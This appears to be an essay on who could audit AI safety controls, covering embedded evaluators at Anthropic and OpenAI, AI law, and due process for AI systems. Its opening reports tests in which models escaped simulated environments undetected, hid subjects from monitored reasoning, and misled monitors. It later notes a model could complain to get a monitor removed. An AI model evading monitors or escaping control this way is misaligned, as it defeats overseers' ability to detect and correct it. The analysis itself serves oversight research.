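Even a log of real work can leave things out. AISI asked models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest environment, about 16 per cent of its runs there ended in an escape that the monitor missed. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that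 needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

Reading a model's reasoning is less useful for catching misbehaviour than it used to be. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model. Newer models are also better at keeping a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions, and it still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

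A model's reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. When Anthropic tested another set of monitors on its earlier break-ins, the ones that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's text led them to treat the environment as simulated. Reviewers should judge an agent's actions before they read its explanation, just as they should judge a block before they read the company's explanation for it. The log should also record what the agent's computer actually sent and received, because a model can leave a plan out of its reasoning more easily than it can keep an upload out of the network traffic.

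## Who could audit AI controls, and what powers would they need?

Independent evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and they could do much of the auditing. But they are currently assigned mainly to look for controls that are missing or too weak, and they can't order a company to change anything. A company could ignore their warnings, as hospital managers in Scotland and New Zealand ignored inspectors' warnings for years.

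### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

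Earlier reviewers had much less freedom. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked for METR under the old terms and based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block it. It did neither, but if it had blocked the review, the public might never have known that one existed.

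In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under the new terms, METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions had a mixed purpose, as hidden reasoning does.

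METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation. METR found that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the details, but the objection about revocation still applies.

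The objection about social ties is harder to act on. Few people understand these systems well enough to audit them, and many of those who do have friends at the companies. Banning anyone with such ties might leave only auditors who can't follow the evidence. It would be more practical to give the same evidence to a second team, chosen by someone else, and see whether the two teams agree.

A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and METR reports that this exposed several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of another Anthropic report. The second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and METR promised to publish again if the final changes affected its opinion. An evaluator without legal powers can put pressure on a company by publishing reviews, but only if the company cares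 about embarrassment.

### OpenAI's pilot

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised.

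Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its assessors' access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, they can study a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning, and review selected tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

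Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because some of the greatest dangers may arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

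| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Limited by agreement, for six staff over four months | Selected models and tests, for six weeks |
| Independence | Nonprofit; some staff have social ties to AI companies | Has done earlier research with OpenAI | Takes no payment; OpenAI approves its staff |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
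| Publication | No veto | Two reports; limits on using what employees say | One report; nothing on internal-only models |
| Power to compel change | None | None | None, but it can take disputes to a board committee |

These terms are still better than OpenAI's older ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. The contract terms were themselves confidential, so assessors could not freely explain the limits on their work, as they now can. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, but it needs a deadline, or a company could delay a report by fixing the problem slowly.

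Goodfire, by contrast, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. The research may well make the models safer, but it should not count as an audit.

### Nobody is looking for excessive controls

No published assignment for evaluators includes looking for controls that are too strict. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of work, all concerning models that try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors missed.

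Starting with missing controls makes sense because a missed danger can do far more harm than a needless refusal. But an evaluator who reports only missed dangers gives the company a reason to tighten its controls and none to relax them, the same lopsided incentives that hospital staff faced.

Evaluators could look for excessive controls with little extra access. OpenAI is already giving Apollo its monitoring systems and records of the behaviour they flagged. Apollo could estimate how many of those flags were false alarms by reading a random sample. METR's job at Anthropic is to check commitments, so it could look for excessive controls too if Anthropic committed to an expiry date for each control. Neither arrangement gives evaluators much contact with the users a control affects, so an audit would also need a way to collect users' complaints.

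### Can staff speak to an auditor?

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered the dispute in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks". OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

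The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company needs to control information that could help attackers, even when the employee sharing it means well. But whichever account is right, the dispute will probably make employees who aren't sure what is permitted say less.

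Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule guards against publishing an employee's honest mistake, but it also lets OpenAI block a true statement that Apollo can't confirm independently. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Auditors should be able to interview staff in private, and the company should agree in writing which subjects staff may discuss. It should never dismiss an employee for discussing those subjects with auditors. If the company suspects a leak, someone outside the employee's management should decide whether there was one.

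### What the law requires

The law could give evaluators the power they lack, but so far it does so mainly in the European Union. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must write a safety framework and report on it to the EU's AI Office. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. The code forbids retaliation against workers who take concerns to the AI Office.

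The AI Act itself binds developers whether or not they sign. From August 2026, it lets the European Commission demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards and restrict a model's sale. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the law would not clearly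 protect an employee who took the same concern to one of them.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and assigns oversight to the state's financial regulator. It does not require outside audits either, and it appears to lack a whistleblower section like California's.

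All three sets of rules mostly address missing safeguards, and none requires a developer to measure its needless restrictions. A regulator could fill this gap by requiring audits of both missing safeguards and needless restrictions, appointing the auditor, and setting a deadline for the developer to fix each problem or explain publicly why it won't. The regulator would also need penalties more moderate than expulsion from Medicare, which US hospitals had little reason to fear.

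### Due process for an AI system

A more ambitious proposal would give some AI systems a right to have restrictions on them reviewed. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) responds to the fear, shared by Bengio and Suleyman, that rights for AI would make it illegal to turn off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon don't think any current system qualifies as a person, and they don't recommend building one that would. They ask what US law should do if someone builds one anyway.

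They assume that such a system would have a right to continue existing, much as people have a right to life. Deleting it would violate that right, but suspending it would not, as long as someone saved its current state and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Suspension would restrict only its liberty, which the law already allows for people in quarantine, in pretrial detention, or committed to a psychiatric hospital. Since suspension would protect the public in almost every case, the principle of using the least restrictive means would rule out deletion.

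Their procedure has several steps:

1. A trusted AI system that is not itself a person watches for published signs of danger, and suspends any system that shows them.
2. A board of humans and AI persons hears the case. The suspended system can't attend, so an agent whom it chose in advance speaks for it and can challenge the evidence.
3. The board gives its reasons and either restores the system or keeps it suspended. Its decision is open to appeal.
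4. The case comes back at regular intervals, when the government may have to show why the suspension should continue. That could include checking whether any new technique would make the system safe.

A system that had already done serious harm would get a trial with a higher standard of proof. Alexander and Simon would treat deletion as a death penalty.

Due process normally includes notice, so that people can respond before they lose something. Warning a dangerous AI system would give it time to escape, so in this case the hearing comes after the suspension. German doctors do the same when they strap down a patient in an emergency and then apply to a judge.

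The proposal's strongest point is its distinction between suspension and deletion, because a mistaken suspension can be undone. But Alexander and Simon admit that a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion. The protection against this is periodic review, which can become a formality. The proposal also relies on a trustworthy monitoring AI, and nobody yet has one for very capable systems.

Civil commitment is also an incomplete model. Germany's constitutional court recognised that committing someone to a hospital does not settle whether staff may strap them down there. A hearing about suspension would likewise not examine everyday controls such as monitoring or limits on an AI agent's tools. Alexander and Simon leave for later work whether an AI person should have privacy from monitoring.

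#### What is useful without AI rights

Several of these protections would help people even if AI systems have no interests. A company that restricts a user's account should tell the user and give a reason. Someone outside the team that runs the control should hear any appeal. At each review, the company, rather than the user, should have to justify keeping the restriction. A full explanation might help an attacker avoid detection, so the user could receive a general one while the auditor sees the details.

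The US Supreme Court's test for how much procedure is due, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), can help a company decide how carefully to review its decisions. It weighs what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what the government would lose by adding it. Suppose a company restricts 1,000 accounts a month, 150 of them wrongly, and a second reviewer would catch 100 of those mistakes. If each review costs $10 and each mistake costs the user $500, the company would spend $10,000 a month to prevent $50,000 of harm. The second review is worthwhile unless it also frees dangerous accounts that do more than $40,000 of damage.

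Saving a model instead of deleting it also helps auditors. After an incident, they can rerun it to find out why it misbehaved and whether a milder control would have stopped it. Alexander and Simon note that Anthropic has already promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists, so the cost seems bearable. Developers still have to guard the saved copy, because a thief could use it.

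Appointing someone to speak for the AI system makes most sense if the system has interests. Even if it has none, a company could assign someone to argue against each control, because reviewers who hear only the case for a restriction are likely to approve it.

### Can a model object?

Anthropic has created a few ways for its models to object. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record its preferences, though it did not promise to act on them. It has let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. Its constitution for Claude, published in 2026, describes a system that lets some copies of Claude used inside the company raise concerns, which Anthropic documents and investigates.

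Such statements are weak evidence about a model's interests. A model might object because it learned from stories in which robots object, or stay silent because its developer trained the objections away. A misaligned model could also complain about a monitor to get it removed.

An auditor can still use a model's objections as tips. If a model writes that a filter blocked 30 harmless web pages during a task, the auditor can read the 30 log entries, but nobody can check a claim that a control makes the model suffer. The auditor should loosen a control only if the log supports the complaint, so that the model gains nothing by exaggerating. The auditor should apply the same test to requests from users and engineers.

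### Publication and security

Companies have good reason to keep parts of an audit secret. If a report explains how an agent got past a monitor, other people could use the same method. Each additional evaluator with access also adds to the risk of a leak. But the company decides what is too dangerous to publish, and the same redactions can hide an embarrassing failure.

Auditors could usually publish how often a control wrongly allows or wrongly blocks actions without revealing which actions get through. If even those rates would help attackers, the auditor could withhold them until the company fixes the problem or a set deadline passes, whichever comes first.

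An outsider with no stake in the company should settle disputes about redactions. That person would need to see the full evidence and sort the redactions by reason, such as security, privacy or commercial advantage. Commercial secrets deserve some protection, but readers should know which redactions are commercial. The full report should also go to a regulator, because even an independent board committee belongs to the organisation under review.

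### Could audits strip away needed controls?

Safety researchers may fear that a company would use an audit for excessive controls as an excuse to remove expensive ones. The fear is reasonable because developers have already loosened safety commitments under competitive pressure. A finding that 15 per cent of blocks are needless could lead to headlines claiming that the safeguard doesn't work.

Auditors will also make mistakes. Suppose 80 of a company's controls are needed, and an auditor wrongly condemns 5 per cent of them. If the company removed every control the auditor condemned, it would lose four that it needs. If a second auditor had to agree to each removal, and independently made mistakes at the same rate, the expected loss would fall to 0.2 needed controls. But two auditors who read the same flawed records may make the same mistake, so the second should collect some evidence of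 its own.

The best safeguard is to make it easier to add a control than to remove one. A regulator could order a company to add a missing control against severe harm within days. If the regulator finds such a control excessive, it should only require the company to try a milder measure in stages, and to show that the danger has not increased before dropping the old one. If the control guards against minor harm, such as rude language, the company could relax or remove it straight away. Staged testing will keep some needless controls in place longer and burden users, so the company should have to publish how long each test has been running.
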